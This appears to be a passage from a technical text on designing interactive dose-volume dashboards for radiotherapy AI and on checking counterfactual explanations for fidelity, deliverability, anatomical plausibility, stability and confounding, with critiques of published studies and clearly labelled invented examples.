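*From black box to white coat* (2026), a Maastricht University doctoral thesis on bringing AI into radiotherapy, describes a counterfactual test that changes the anatomy. Researchers systematically varied the size of a tumour shown to a detection model and recorded when the output changed. Doctors can easily use such a result. If a model stopped detecting tumours below a hypothetical 8 mm, for example, a doctor would know to search for smaller ones unaided. But a treatment plan depends on the shapes and positions of many structures at once, so this method of varying a single number does not carry over to plans without the constraints and re-optimisation described above.

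The thesis presents counterfactuals as a promising alternative to heat maps, which it describes as hard to interpret and liable to mislead professionals. It nevertheless concludes that current explanation methods, including counterfactuals, do not yet meet the safety requirements of radiotherapy. A scoping review of cancer imaging led by Fotopoulos (2026) similarly found that most of the research concentrates on visualisation rather than quantitative measures, and that few of the models are reproducible or in clinical use.

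Most of the 206 radiotherapy and radiology professionals surveyed in *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability* (Heising, 2023) already seemed to trust AI highly, according to the preliminary analysis. Heising had expected that explanations might be needed to overcome distrust, but more explanation may not address the right problem. For users like these, a counterfactual is worth building if it helps them find the plans they should reject.

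## Designing an interactive dose-volume dashboard

A counterfactual explanation answers one question about a plan, but an oncologist reviewing a difficult case usually has several, and each answer prompts another. They might ask what would happen to the heart if the lung received less dose, then whether other patients with a tumour in the same position fare any better. An interactive dashboard lets the oncologist explore these questions without sending the plan back to a planner each time. Most of its components already exist in some product or prototype. The hard part is deciding what each one should show, because a display that leaves something out can make a poor plan look good.

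### Dose-volume curves and the scan

Oncologists already know how to read a dose-volume histogram (DVH), so its curves belong at the centre of the screen. The dashboard needs more than these curves, because a DVH doesn't show where in a structure the dose falls, and two plans with identical curves can have hot spots in different places.

In an invented example, a rectum is divided into five equal blocks from front to back. One plan gives the blocks 50, 40, 30, 18 and 12 Gy, and another gives them the same doses in reverse order. Both plans have the same DVH, with a mean dose of 30 Gy and a V20 of 60%. In the first plan, the hot spot is at the front, next to the prostate, where some high dose is hard to avoid. In the second, it is at the back, away from the target, which suggests a badly chosen beam or a wrong contour. A normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) model that uses only the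 mean dose would give both plans the same risk.

Some clinical limits also depend on position. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) lists the limits that Massachusetts General Hospital commonly applied to brain tumours treated to 60 Gy. The brainstem had to stay below 54 Gy at its centre but could receive up to 60 Gy on its surface. If the dose-volume curve shows 2% of the brainstem above 54 Gy, the plan may or may not comply, depending on where that 2% lies.

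The remedy is to link the curve to the scan. When the oncologist clicks on the brainstem curve at 54 Gy, the software can highlight the tissue that receives at least that dose and open the slice that contains most of it. The software already has the dose at every point, because it used those doses to compute the curve.

### Protocol limits

The dashboard lists the treatment protocol's limits beside the curves. The plan below is invented, but the limits come from *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, which used a prescription of 76 Gy.

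| Structure | Limit | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | D98 at least 76 Gy | 76.3 Gy |
| Rectum | V70 at most 20% | 19.6% |
| Rectum | V50 at most 50% | 33% |
| Bladder | V70 at most 20% | 8% |
| Bladder | V55 at most 50% | 16% |
| Femoral head | V50 at most 5% | 0% |

Showing the margin for each of the six limits is more informative than showing six green ticks. The rectum meets its V70 limit by 0.4 percentage points, so a small correction to its contour could turn the pass into a fail, while the bladder is 12 points under its limit. An oncologist who sees this may ask whether the plan could move some dose from the rectum to the bladder.

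The designer also has to decide whether the software should block a plan that misses a limit. In one of the brain tumour cases that Müller and colleagues studied, the doctor put target coverage ahead of a hard limit on the brainstem. Dosimetrists usually keep to such limits, but doctors don't always, and the researchers had set only loose bounds in the software to avoid restricting doctors. A warning with a prompt for a written reason preserves this freedom and records the decision.

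Planners sometimes relax dose limits. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of stomach cancer, relaxed the limits on the organs with the largest violations when the optimiser could find no plan that met them all. This is reasonable, but if the dashboard then checks the plan against the relaxed limits, every line will show a pass, even where the plan exceeds the protocol's limits. The dashboard should display the protocol's limit next to the one the optimiser used.

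### Comparison with past patients

A protocol sets the same limits for every patient, although a bladder that overlaps the target can't be spared as well as one that lies two centimetres away. A reference band accounts for this difference. The software finds earlier patients with similar anatomy and shades the range of their DVH curves behind the new patient's curve. If the new patient's bladder curve runs above the band, the plan gives the bladder more dose than similar patients' bladders received.

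*Todd McNutt* is Freeman's interview with the physicist who led the development of Plan AI, a commercial tool of this kind. The tool uses knowledge-based planning to predict the average dose each organ would receive and the best achievable dose. McNutt steers the optimiser towards the best achievable dose because planners who aim for the average will settle for average plans. He also recommends the prediction to doctors reviewing a colleague's plan, since they otherwise can't know how good a plan the patient's anatomy allows. McNutt co-founded the company behind Plan AI. He says the tool improved almost all the plans in external tests but gives no figures.

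A band around the average helps an oncologist checking AI plans spot unusual ones. A line at the best achievable dose also reveals ordinary plans that could be better, but it causes more false alarms because no prediction of what is achievable is exact. Either way, the display should show how many patients the reference is based on, which may be a handful for a rare tumour.

A percentile condenses the comparison into one number. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans*, built such a score at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona from the plans of 463 clinical trial patients. The software divides each dose figure in the protocol by its limit, which gives

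sᵢ = 100 × (figure i ÷ its limit) + 0.000001,

and combines the results in a geometric mean,

score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).

The plan's percentile ranks this score against those of past plans on the same protocol. A large language model, LLaMA-4, retrieves the percentile and a list of missed limits, then writes a short summary. Cui and colleagues adapted the score from work by Leone, who found that it correlated strongly with doctors' ratings.

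The formula's geometric mean lets low values mask one large violation, although Cui and colleagues argue that it prevents this. A plan in which three organs receive 40% of their limits and a fourth receives 150% scores about 56, whereas an ordinary average would be 67.5. A plan that keeps all four organs at 70% scores 70, so the plan with the serious violation appears better. Zeros distort the score even more. If three organs are exactly at their limits and the fourth figure is zero, the score drops to 1. The published list of dose figures also covers only healthy organs, so underdosing the tumour would tend to improve a plan's rank.

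In the tests, the system estimated percentiles for 62 plans that Cui and colleagues had kept out of its library. The percentile of the closest past plan was off by 1.7 points on average and never by more than five. A weighted average of the four closest plans was within five points in 92% of cases. These results are less impressive than they look. The system begins its search by picking the past plans with the nearest geometric mean, and the geometric mean is what determines the percentile, so a close match is almost guaranteed. The researchers also tuned the search settings on the test plans themselves. (The paper's totals disagree as well: it reports 614 plans, but its library and test set add up to 641.)

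In every test case, LLaMA-4 reproduced the computed percentiles and the limits the plan missed without error. This accuracy matters because a misquoted dose would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the percentile agrees with an oncologist's view of the plan. Cui and colleagues intend to test that next.

The percentile also compares a plan with those of all patients on the same protocol, whatever their anatomy. The best possible plan for a patient whose tumour wraps around the spinal cord could still rank near the bottom. A dashboard that shows a percentile should put it beside the target coverage and any missed limits, and preferably calculate it among patients with similar anatomy.

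### Pareto navigation

None of the components so far lets the oncologist change the plan. Computing a new plan for every request would take minutes, which is too slow for exploration. In Pareto navigation, the optimiser instead computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans beforehand, each with different weights on the goals, and the software blends them as the user moves a slider.

Each goal has its own slider, and the number of plans needed grows with the number of goals, n. Müller and colleagues give n + 1 as the minimum and used about 4n. *Dosimetric comparison of VMAT standard optimization (SO) and multi‐criteria optimization (MCO)*, which used the same planning system, RayStation, gives 2n as the minimum for a workable approximation and also used 4n. In Müller and colleagues' study, the prostate cases had nine sliders on average and the brain cases 15, or roughly 36 and 60 plans per patient.

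Blending works because dose is proportional to beam intensity. If x₁ and x₂ are the intensities of two plans and A is the matrix that converts intensity into dose, then

A(0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂) = 0.6Ax₁ + 0.4Ax₂.

A plan that mixes the intensities 60:40 therefore delivers a 60:40 mix of the two doses at every point. The table shows this for another invented organ with five equal blocks.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Blend, 60:40 |
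|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 50 Gy | 10 Gy | 34.0 Gy |
| Block 2 | 40 Gy | 15 Gy | 30.0 Gy |
| Block 3 | 30 Gy | 18 Gy | 25.2 Gy |
| Block 4 | 18 Gy | 32 Gy | 23.6 Gy |
| Block 5 | 12 Gy | 35 Gy | 21.2 Gy |
| Mean dose | 30 Gy | 22 Gy | 26.8 Gy |
| V20 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| V40 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The mean dose blends the same way as the dose at each point, so it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 22 = 26.8 Gy. Volume figures such as V20 and V40 can't be blended this way. Blending the two V20 values would give 52%, but every block of the blended plan receives more than 20 Gy, so its true V20 is 100%. Blending the V40 values would give 24%, but the true V40 is zero. Blending the two DVH curves wouldn't help, because the result depends on which block received which dose, and the curves don't contain that information. The software has to blend the dose point by point and recalculate the volumes each time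 the slider moves.

A blend of two acceptable plans may therefore also be unacceptable. If the limit on V20 were 60%, both original plans would meet it and the blend would fail. The optimiser's usual penalties are more predictable. A squared penalty, for example, is convex, so the blend's penalty is never higher than the weighted average of the two original penalties. Navigation therefore tends to produce sensible plans, but the dashboard still has to check the protocol limits at every slider position.

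### From the preview to the deliverable plan

The blended dose on the screen is a preview. The treatment machine shapes its beams with a multileaf collimator, a set of narrow metal leaves that slide in and out, so the software has to convert the blended intensities into leaf positions within limits on leaf speed, dose rate and delivery time. The resulting plan only approximates the blend. When the clinical dose engine recalculates the dose, a V20 of 24% in the preview might become 26%.

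Developers can narrow this gap by blending plans that the software has already divided into leaf shapes, which brings the preview closer to the final dose. The research version of RayStation that the doctors used worked this way, whereas the commercial version at Müller and colleagues' hospital blended beam intensities. Whichever method a dashboard uses, it should keep the approve button inactive until the recalculated dose appears, and draw the preview's curves behind the final ones so that the oncologist can see what changed.

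### What happened when doctors used the sliders

Müller and colleagues gave doctors precomputed plans for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 whose prostate had been removed. The hospital had already treated all of them, and the doctors navigated without seeing the dosimetrists' original plans. Prostate sessions took 10 minutes on average, including creating the deliverable plan. The average fell from 13 minutes over the first five cases to 7 over the last five. Brain sessions took 16 minutes.

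Hospital staff estimated that ordinary review took a doctor about 7 minutes for a prostate plan and 20 to 25 minutes for a brain plan, including repeat rounds with the planner. By these estimates, a practised doctor would spend no extra time on prostate cases and save 5 to 10 minutes on brain cases. The saving is uncertain because it comes from comparing recorded times with estimates from interviews.

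The doctors' plans differed from the dosimetrists' but were not clearly better. The prostate plans gave less high dose to the rectum and bladder but covered less of the target, and the brain plans gave the brainstem a higher maximum dose. Two weeks later the doctors compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. For brain tumours they preferred the dosimetrist's plan in six cases and their own in three, with no preference in the rest. For prostate cancer they preferred the dosimetrist's plan in six cases and their own in two. A second prostate doctor, who had not navigated any plans, preferred the navigated plans by five to three. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the doctors considered every plan acceptable. A navigated plan evidently depends on who moves the sliders, so a doctor's choice of plan is weak evidence of its quality.

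The sliders are also imprecise. Müller and colleagues note that a doctor who lowers an organ's slider to remove a hot spot may lower the dose in a different part of that organ. Giving each region its own slider would help, but 15 sliders are already a lot to manage. Müller and colleagues suggest starting from a plan based on past patients and offering only a few sliders for small adjustments. The display should also keep the previous DVH visible as a dashed line, as theirs did, so that the user can see what each slider movement changes.

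### Dose predictors that users can steer

A neural network can replace the precomputed plans by predicting the dose for any setting of the sliders. In *Generating Pareto optimal dose distributions for radiation therapy treatment planning*, Nguyen, Sadeghnejad Barkousaraie and colleagues (2019) made 1,200 plans for each of 70 prostate patients, varying the weights on the organs at random. They used the plans from 60 of the patients to train a network to predict the dose from the contours and the weights. A prediction takes 1.7 seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for optimisation and dose calculation.

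In the 10 patients kept for testing, the predicted mean dose was off by an average of 3.4% of the prescription for the target and 3.7% for the rectum. On a 60 Gy prescription, 3.7% is 2.2 Gy, so an oncologist who moves a slider and sees the mean rectal dose fall by 1 Gy can't be sure that a real plan would show the same fall. The errors in two predictions for the same patient may partly cancel, but the reported averages don't show whether they do. The dashboard should at least show the typical error next to the predicted dose.

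When users navigate among precomputed plans, the beam directions normally stay fixed. *Using Deep Learning to Predict Beam-Tunable Pareto Optimal Dose Distribution* (2020) presents a predictor for prostate plans that also lets the user change the number and direction of the beams, including to arrangements outside the usual protocol.

*Demo* (Gao, Arberet and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent dose predictor from Siemens Healthineers and Varian for head and neck cancer, with sliders for sparing each organ and for keeping the dose even across the target. Loading a patient's data takes about half a minute. Each prediction then takes 30 milliseconds, and displaying it takes another 1.5 seconds. The display shows the dose on the scan and, below it, the DVHs of the new and previous predictions together.

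Neither this prediction nor Nguyen and colleagues' is a deliverable plan. Eclipse, Varian's planning system, can't optimise directly towards a three-dimensional dose, so Gao and colleagues' software takes points from the predicted DVHs, adds margins and passes the results to the optimiser as goals. This step discards most of the network's information about where the dose should fall, so the final plan may put a hot spot somewhere the preview didn't show one.

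Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the predicted curves and those the final plans achieved varied less than with RapidPlan, Varian's existing product, for all 15 organs compared. For one patient, they also made deliverable plans from two slider settings, one favouring the organs and one favouring an even target dose. The organ-favouring setting lowered the mean dose to 13 of 16 organs, by up to 1.7 Gy, but slightly raised it for the lips, mouth and shoulders. A dashboard should report such increases after the final calculation, because the user had asked for lower organ doses. The study didn't measure clinicians' decisions, so it can't show whether the sliders improve a review.

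### Predicted outcomes: the ARCliDS display

Sliders show what dose is possible but not what the patient gains or loses from it. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, by Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), presents a web application that addresses this during treatment. The application recommends a dose for each remaining session, based on how the patient has responded so far. In the lung cancer version, the patient has had about 20 of 30 sessions, and the software considers 1.5 to 4 Gy for each of the last ten. In the liver cancer version, the patient has had three large doses followed by a month's break, and the range for the last two sessions is 1 to 15 Gy.

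The interface has four panels. One takes the patient's data and the doctor's notes, and another produces a report. The main panel plots tumour control probability (TCP) on the horizontal axis against normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) on the vertical axis. Each point is a possible dose, coloured from yellow for the lowest to red for the highest, so the doctor can see how both probabilities rise with dose. A green diamond marks the recommended dose. The bottom right corner is ideal, since tumour control is certain there and the probability of complications is zero.

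The main strength of this layout is that it shows the alternatives alongside the recommendation. For each of 13 features, such as tumour volume or the level of a protein in the blood, the fourth panel plots the distribution in the training population and marks the new patient's value. A value far out in the tail shows the doctor that the model was trained on few such patients. Each plot covers only one feature, so a patient with an unusual combination of ordinary values would look typical. Niraula and colleagues also warn that two laboratories can report quite different levels for the same blood sample, which could make an ordinary patient look unusual or the reverse.

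The background colour of the main plot needs more care. It represents TCP × (1 − NTCP), the score that the software is designed to increase. A dose with a TCP of 72% and an NTCP of 15% scores 0.61, and so does one with a TCP of 80% and an NTCP of 23.5%, but many patients and doctors would not regard these as equivalent. The lung model's training also added two points to the score if TCP exceeded 70% and NTCP stayed below 17.2%, or one point if TCP was only above 50% and NTCP below 50%. With these bonuses the first dose scores 2.61 and the second 1.61, but both have the same background colour, so a doctor couldn't tell from the colour why the software ranks the first so much higher.

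The uncertainty bars come from training five versions of the model and measuring how much their outputs differ. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system with clinicians, in which the bars showed the standard error of the mean, or the standard deviation of the five outputs divided by √5. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the bar extends 2.2 points either way. Training 20 versions with the same standard deviation would halve the bar without adding any knowledge about the patient. The bars also omit errors that all five versions share because they learned from the same records. Some clinicians in the study commented on how small the bars were.

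The detailed data covered only 67 lung patients and 71 liver patients. When Niraula and colleagues tested the lung model on patients held back from training, its area under the curve averaged 0.73 for tumour control and 0.79 for complications. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. For the liver model the figures were 0.74 and 0.68, and they varied widely between test splits. In the adaptive liver group, treatment failed to control only one patient's tumour, and seven patients had complications. Because the data included so few failures, the liver model predicts high tumour control for everyone, and its estimate hardly changes across the whole range of doses. Someone reading the plot could mistake this for evidence that a lower dose would be just as effective. The display should grey out doses that few earlier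 patients received and show how many failures and complications each estimate is based on.

Even the direction of the curve is partly an assumption. The first version of the model sometimes predicted trends that made no physical sense, so Niraula and colleagues forced both probabilities to rise with dose. This constraint is sound radiobiology, but a doctor shouldn't read the rising curve as a finding from the data.

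The recommendations can't be checked against a correct dose, because none is known. Niraula and colleagues counted a recommendation as an improvement if, for example, it was higher than the dose given to a patient who had no side effects but whose tumour returned. By this standard, the software improved 74% of the bad decisions for lung cancer and 30% for liver cancer. But any higher dose counts as an improvement for such a patient, even one that would have caused serious harm.

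### Recording the decision

The last component is a record of what the oncologist saw and decided. It should include the plan and predictions on the screen, the software version, the final decision and the reason for any override. If a bug were discovered later, clinic staff would need the version to identify which patients' decisions had relied on the faulty software. Niraula and colleagues found a bug after five clinicians had finished their evaluations, and had to discard the results of the three who did not want to repeat them.

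Such a record can't show whether the AI influenced the decision unless it also contains the oncologist's judgement from before they saw the AI's output. In the 2025 study, clinicians first saw the patient's history, scans and treatment plan, entered a dose for the remaining sessions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The software then locked this answer and opened the AI page, where they entered a dose again. Each pair of answers allows a rough inference, which Niraula and colleagues set out as follows.

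| First answer | Second answer | Did the AI influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the AI's | Unchanged | Impossible to tell |
| Similar to the AI's | Changed | Yes, through the predicted outcomes |
| Different from the AI's | Unchanged | No |
| Different from the AI's | Changed | Yes |

About half of the answers changed. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because some people change their minds when they look at a case twice, even without an AI. All the clinicians worked in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look, or show whether judging first leads to better decisions.

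An oncologist who has already seen the AI's recommended dose may find it hard to imagine a different one, which is a reason to have oncologists record their own judgment first. Committing to an answer also makes them work through the case and exposes disagreement that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, people may defend what they have written down, so a step that reduces over-reliance on the AI could also increase under-reliance.

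Making a first judgement also takes time. Niraula and colleagues designed their evaluation so that a clinician could give both answers for eight or nine patients in under an hour, a target of about seven minutes per patient. If a first judgement added three minutes to each review, an oncologist who approves ten plans a week would spend an extra half hour a week on it.

A first judgement is also easier to give for a dose than for a plan. Three minutes is too short to draw up a rival plan, but it is enough for an oncologist to look at the scan and contours and note which organ worries them most and how much target coverage they would give up to spare it. The dashboard can then open the AI plan showing that organ's dose-volume curve first. Even this may take too long in online adaptive radiotherapy, where the patient is on the treatment table, so a department could instead ask for first judgements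 on a random sample of plans reviewed at the desk.

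## Checking an explanation before clinicians use it

An oncologist approving a plan has no time to test whether the explanation shown with it is true, so the hospital has to do that before it installs the tool and again after each software update. Published research offers few examples to follow. A critical review of explainable AI in radiotherapy, published in February 2026, found that many studies favour explanations that are easy to interpret but neglect fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. They also seldom test explanations with their intended users. Cancer research more widely has the same gap. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a review of 69 studies by Mohamed and colleagues, in which 87% lacked a rigorous assessment of the explanations and 83% did not involve clinicians.

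The purpose of an explanation determines how strict the checks need to be. The radiotherapy review distinguishes five purposes: discovering new knowledge, verifying a model, improving it, letting clinicians verify an output, and justifying a decision or suggesting an action. A physicist verifying a model can learn from an impossible input, because a strange response may expose a flaw, but an oncologist who wants to act on an explanation needs the alternative it describes to be possible. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* therefore has developers state the purpose first. It assigns the technical tests to data scientists and has clinicians judge whether the explanation fits clinical reasoning.

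The checks below are for counterfactual explanations that an oncologist may act on. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, found that standard evaluation protocols are still scarce, so the pass criteria are suggestions for a department to adapt.

| Check | Pass criterion | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated change alter the model's output? | The original model, rerun with the change, gives the stated output | The output moves less than stated, or no more than it does between identical runs |
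| Can the machine deliver the alternative? | The clinical dose engine confirms the stated doses, and every mandatory limit holds | The improvement shrinks, or another structure gets worse |
| Is the anatomy plausible? | Specialists reject altered scans no more often than real ones | Organs overlap or have walls in the wrong place |
| Does the explanation survive retraining? | Retrained versions agree on the direction and roughly on the size of the change | The advice reverses, or its size changes several-fold |
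| Does the output respond to dose? | Predictions for new patients get worse without the correct dose | The model scores as well without it |

### Does the change alter the output?

An explanation can look medically sensible and still misdescribe the model. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. An accurate explanation would highlight that background even though it makes no medical sense, while one that highlighted the tumour would reassure a doctor but be wrong about the model. Developers therefore have to test whether an explanation matches the model (fidelity) separately from whether it seems medically sensible (plausibility).

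To check a counterfactual, the tester feeds the changed input into the original model. This is necessary because some tools search a simpler approximation of the model to save time, and others round the answer for display. In the earlier parotid example, lowering the gland's mean dose from 30 to 28.3 Gy reduced the predicted risk of dry mouth to 20%. If the screen rounded this reduction down to "1 Gy less", the formula would give a risk of 21.6%, and the explanation would fail. When an explanation changes two inputs, the tester should also undo each change in turn. If the output does not change, that input change was unnecessary.

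A feature attribution needs a different test because it does not include an alternative to try. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* recommends masking the regions that the explanation highlights and measuring how much the prediction falls. If it barely falls, the model was relying on something else. For CT and X-ray tools that must work fast, the review suggests masking in 5 to 10 steps.

Both tests assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, list this among the assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. Some AI planners don't meet it. Abrar and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent, for example, chose its actions partly at random. If the bladder dose varies by 1 Gy between identical runs, a 0.5 Gy drop in a single run after a change doesn't show that the change caused it. The tester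 has to run the planner several times with and without the change and compare the average doses.

### Can the machine deliver the alternative?

The physicist can mostly check an explanation by re-optimising the plan and recalculating the dose, as described earlier. The physicist should decide in advance how far the recalculated saving may fall short of the predicted one, because it is easy to excuse a drop from 1.7 Gy to 0.9 Gy afterwards.

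Timing can also make an alternative useless. Liu and Mohd Sharef (2026), in *From Explanation to Clinical Feasibility*, reviewed 74 studies of AI for stroke, where treatment works only within a limited time. They describe counterfactuals that are "mathematically valid yet clinically unusable" because they ignore treatment windows or the range over which a variable can change. For example, a model might correctly calculate that a patient's outlook would have been better with treatment two hours earlier, but no doctor can now arrange that. The review is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, and it found no counterfactual interface in use for acute stroke care, so its criticism is based on weaknesses in the research rather than on failures in clinical use.

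This problem also arises in radiotherapy, because delivered dose cannot be removed. Suppose the parotid gland gets 1 Gy in each of 30 sessions. Before treatment, lowering the total from 30 to 28.3 Gy means cutting the dose by about 6% in every session. After 20 sessions, reaching the same total requires a 17% cut in each of the last ten, which may reduce target coverage far more. A tool that treats the total dose as freely adjustable will recommend the same change before treatment and after session 20.

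Liu and Mohd Sharef conclude that clinicians should be able to give the system their constraints before it searches. In a planning tool, these would include the dose already delivered, the mandatory limits and the time left before the patient has to leave the table.

### Is the anatomy plausible?

Goal counterfactuals don't change the patient's anatomy, so they don't need this check. For those that alter a scan, the most instructive test comes from cardiology. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents software that explains a model for predicting high blood pressure from heart MRI. The user chooses one or more of three structures: the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscular wall around it and the cavity of the right ventricle. The software pastes these from one patient's scan into another's. If the prediction flips, the composite scan is a counterfactual.

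The software made 23,226 composites from 100 scans. Replacing all three structures flipped 24% of the predictions. Replacing only the muscular wall flipped none of the 3,318 predictions, although a thickened wall is one of the first things doctors look for in severe cases.

Guo and colleagues first checked a random set of composites with the program that outlines the heart in ordinary scans, and it found the structures without difficulty. They then showed composites to a paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist. Both found the approach easier to interpret than many existing methods, but the cardiologist saw faults that the program had missed, such as a right ventricle with a double wall. "You can manipulate the image but that's not what a real person looks like," he said. He also pointed out that the left ventricle's wall and cavity share a boundary, so changing one changes the other.

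The zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the wall. Other results suggest that the model does use it, since replacing the right cavity flipped 15% of predictions and replacing the wall as well raised this to 23%. The zero might be a software artefact. The program starts copying at the centre of a structure, but the centre of a ring-shaped wall lies in the cavity, so the program may have left the wall unchanged. A developer should check that the input changed before drawing conclusions from an unchanged output.

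One cardiologist showed that the automated check wasn't sufficient, but two experts are too few to establish how often such composites fail. In a larger test, specialists could review a mix of real and altered scans, without being told which is which, and mark any that no patient could have. If they rejected 2 of 50 real scans and 15 of 50 altered ones, the tool would fail the test.

Making the images more realistic makes the explanation less specific. A rectum that moves 3 mm forward presses on the prostate, so a realistic scan has to show both organs moving. The change is then larger than the smallest one that would alter the output, and the reader can no longer attribute the effect to the rectum alone. Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off for the heart.

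### Does the explanation survive retraining?

Training a model on slightly different patients slightly changes its weights. If its explanations change a lot, they reflect which patients happened to be in the training data. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends measuring this variation by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the original patients, with repeats allowed, and comparing the resulting explanations.

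In the dry-mouth formula, suppose retraining moves D₅₀, the dose at which the risk reaches 50%, up or down by 2 Gy. The patient's gland still receives 30 Gy, and the oncologist still asks how to lower the risk to 20%.

| D₅₀ | Risk at 30 Gy | Reduction needed to reach 20% | Effect of a 1.7 Gy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 Gy | 28% | 3.1 Gy | 4.5 points lower |
| 40 Gy | 24% | 1.7 Gy | 4.0 points lower |
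| 42 Gy | 21% | 0.3 Gy | 3.6 points lower |

The estimated dose reduction needed to bring this patient's risk to 20% varies tenfold, from a trivial adjustment to one that might endanger target coverage, but the estimated effect of a fixed reduction hardly varies. A dashboard built on an uncertain outcome model should therefore display "1.7 Gy less would lower the risk by about four points" rather than "you need 1.7 Gy less to reach 20%".

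The developer should run this check patient by patient. Liu and Mohd Sharef found that explanations in stroke research are stable when averaged over a population but unstable for individuals. The average score can be good even when the advice reverses for some patients.

### Does the output respond to dose?

The brain tumour model of Huisman and colleagues shows why counterfactual predictions need a separate check. It predicts a follow-up MRI from the scan before radiotherapy and the planned dose. Its images of a brain after 80% or 120% of the planned dose look convincing, and its image scores are good, but those scores provide almost no evidence about whether these images are accurate.

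Huisman and colleagues trained four versions of the model, all of which received the first MRI and the number of days since it. One version received no treatment information, one received the dose map, one the chemotherapy data, and one both. Adding the dose map did not measurably improve the predictions. The version with no treatment information did about as well as the version with both on similarity to the real scans (0.89 against 0.88), and the version with chemotherapy data alone did best on two other measures of image error.

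A model can score well without using the dose because most of the brain looks much the same months later. Huisman and colleagues compared scans from before and after treatment and measured an average local change in volume of about 7%. A model that largely reproduced the first scan would therefore score well, so a developer should also report the score obtained by using the unaltered first scan as the prediction.

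A better similarity score wouldn't show that a model correctly predicts the effect of a different dose. The score compares the predicted image with a real follow-up scan, which exists only for the treatment the patient received. If the patient received the full dose, there is no scan of the same patient after 80% of it. Two models could therefore score equally well on the real scans and disagree completely about what a lower dose would have done.

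In Huisman and colleagues' counterfactual images, the model predicts less tissue loss at lower doses, which agrees with earlier studies of the irradiated brain. They regard this as a sign that the model is reliable despite the small dataset, though they also state that the simulations are for demonstration only. This is weak evidence of reliability because all the patients had the same standard treatment. The dose in the training data therefore varied mainly from place to place within each brain, and it was highest where the tumour and the surgery had been. A model can learn from such data that tissue near the tumour changes more, without learning how much of the change the radiation caused.

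There are two other reasons for doubt. Multiplying the dose by 1.2 probably takes the high-dose region beyond the range of the training data, where Huisman and colleagues expect implausible predictions. The full model also overestimated the volume of fluid in the brain by about 3%, which matters because readers are meant to compare the size of the fluid-filled spaces in the counterfactual images.

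For a stronger check, the developer would swap dose maps between patients the model has never seen and measure whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, the model has not learned anything useful from dose. The check requires patients who received different doses, and many more than the two in this test set, even though those two provide hundreds of image slices.

### What would happen to the patient

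A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about treatment. A counterfactual explanation keeps the model fixed, changes its input and reports the difference

f(x, d′) − f(x, d),

where x describes the patient, d is the planned dose and d′ the alternative. The oncologist wants to know

Y(d′) − Y(d),

the difference between what would happen to this patient under each dose. Only one of these outcomes will ever occur, so nobody can measure the difference directly. Shmueli and colleagues explain that the first quantity rests on correlations in the training data, while estimating the second requires assumptions about how those data came about.

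The association between dose and survival differs from the effect of dose on survival when doctors give sicker patients different doses. In an invented archive of 200 patients, doctors mostly prescribed 66 Gy to fitter patients and 60 Gy to frailer ones. The dose made no difference to survival in either group.

| Alive after two years | 60 Gy | 66 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitter patients | 14 of 20 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
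| Frailer patients | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All patients | 38 of 100 (38%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

A model without data on frailty can learn only from the bottom row. The oncologist will read that the patient's chance of survival would be 62% with 66 Gy, compared with 38% with 60 Gy. This explanation describes the model accurately, the machine can deliver 66 Gy, and retraining gives much the same answer. The explanation even passes the dose check, because removing the dose makes the predictions worse. But a patient treated on this advice would gain nothing from the extra 6 Gy and would probably have more side effects. If doctors had instead given the higher dose to patients with larger tumours, the same mechanism could have made a helpful dose look harmful.

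This error, called confounding, has occurred in practice. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, discuss a model that rated asthma as protective against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better because hospitals sent them to intensive care more readily. The model's prediction was defensible as a forecast under usual care, but it would have been dangerous to use it as a reason to withhold intensive care from someone with asthma.

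Separating the rows of the table removes the error only under three conditions, which Shmueli and colleagues describe. The records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of dose and the outcome. Each kind of patient must also have had some chance of receiving either dose. If every frail patient had received 60 Gy, the archive would contain no evidence about how 66 Gy affects them. Finally, each dose must mean the same treatment for every patient, which it doesn't if some received 60 Gy in 30 sessions and others in 20. The glioma data fail the second condition because no patient was on a protocol with 20% less dose.

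Before a hospital accepts an outcome counterfactual, the developer should ask the doctors who treated the patients why they chose each dose, and check whether the records contain those reasons. The best available test is whether the model can reproduce the difference found in a randomised trial that compared two doses. If it can't, clinicians shouldn't trust its other counterfactuals. Where no such trial exists, the screen should present a lower risk as the model's prediction, not as an established fact about the patient. These checks are harder when outcome data are sparse.

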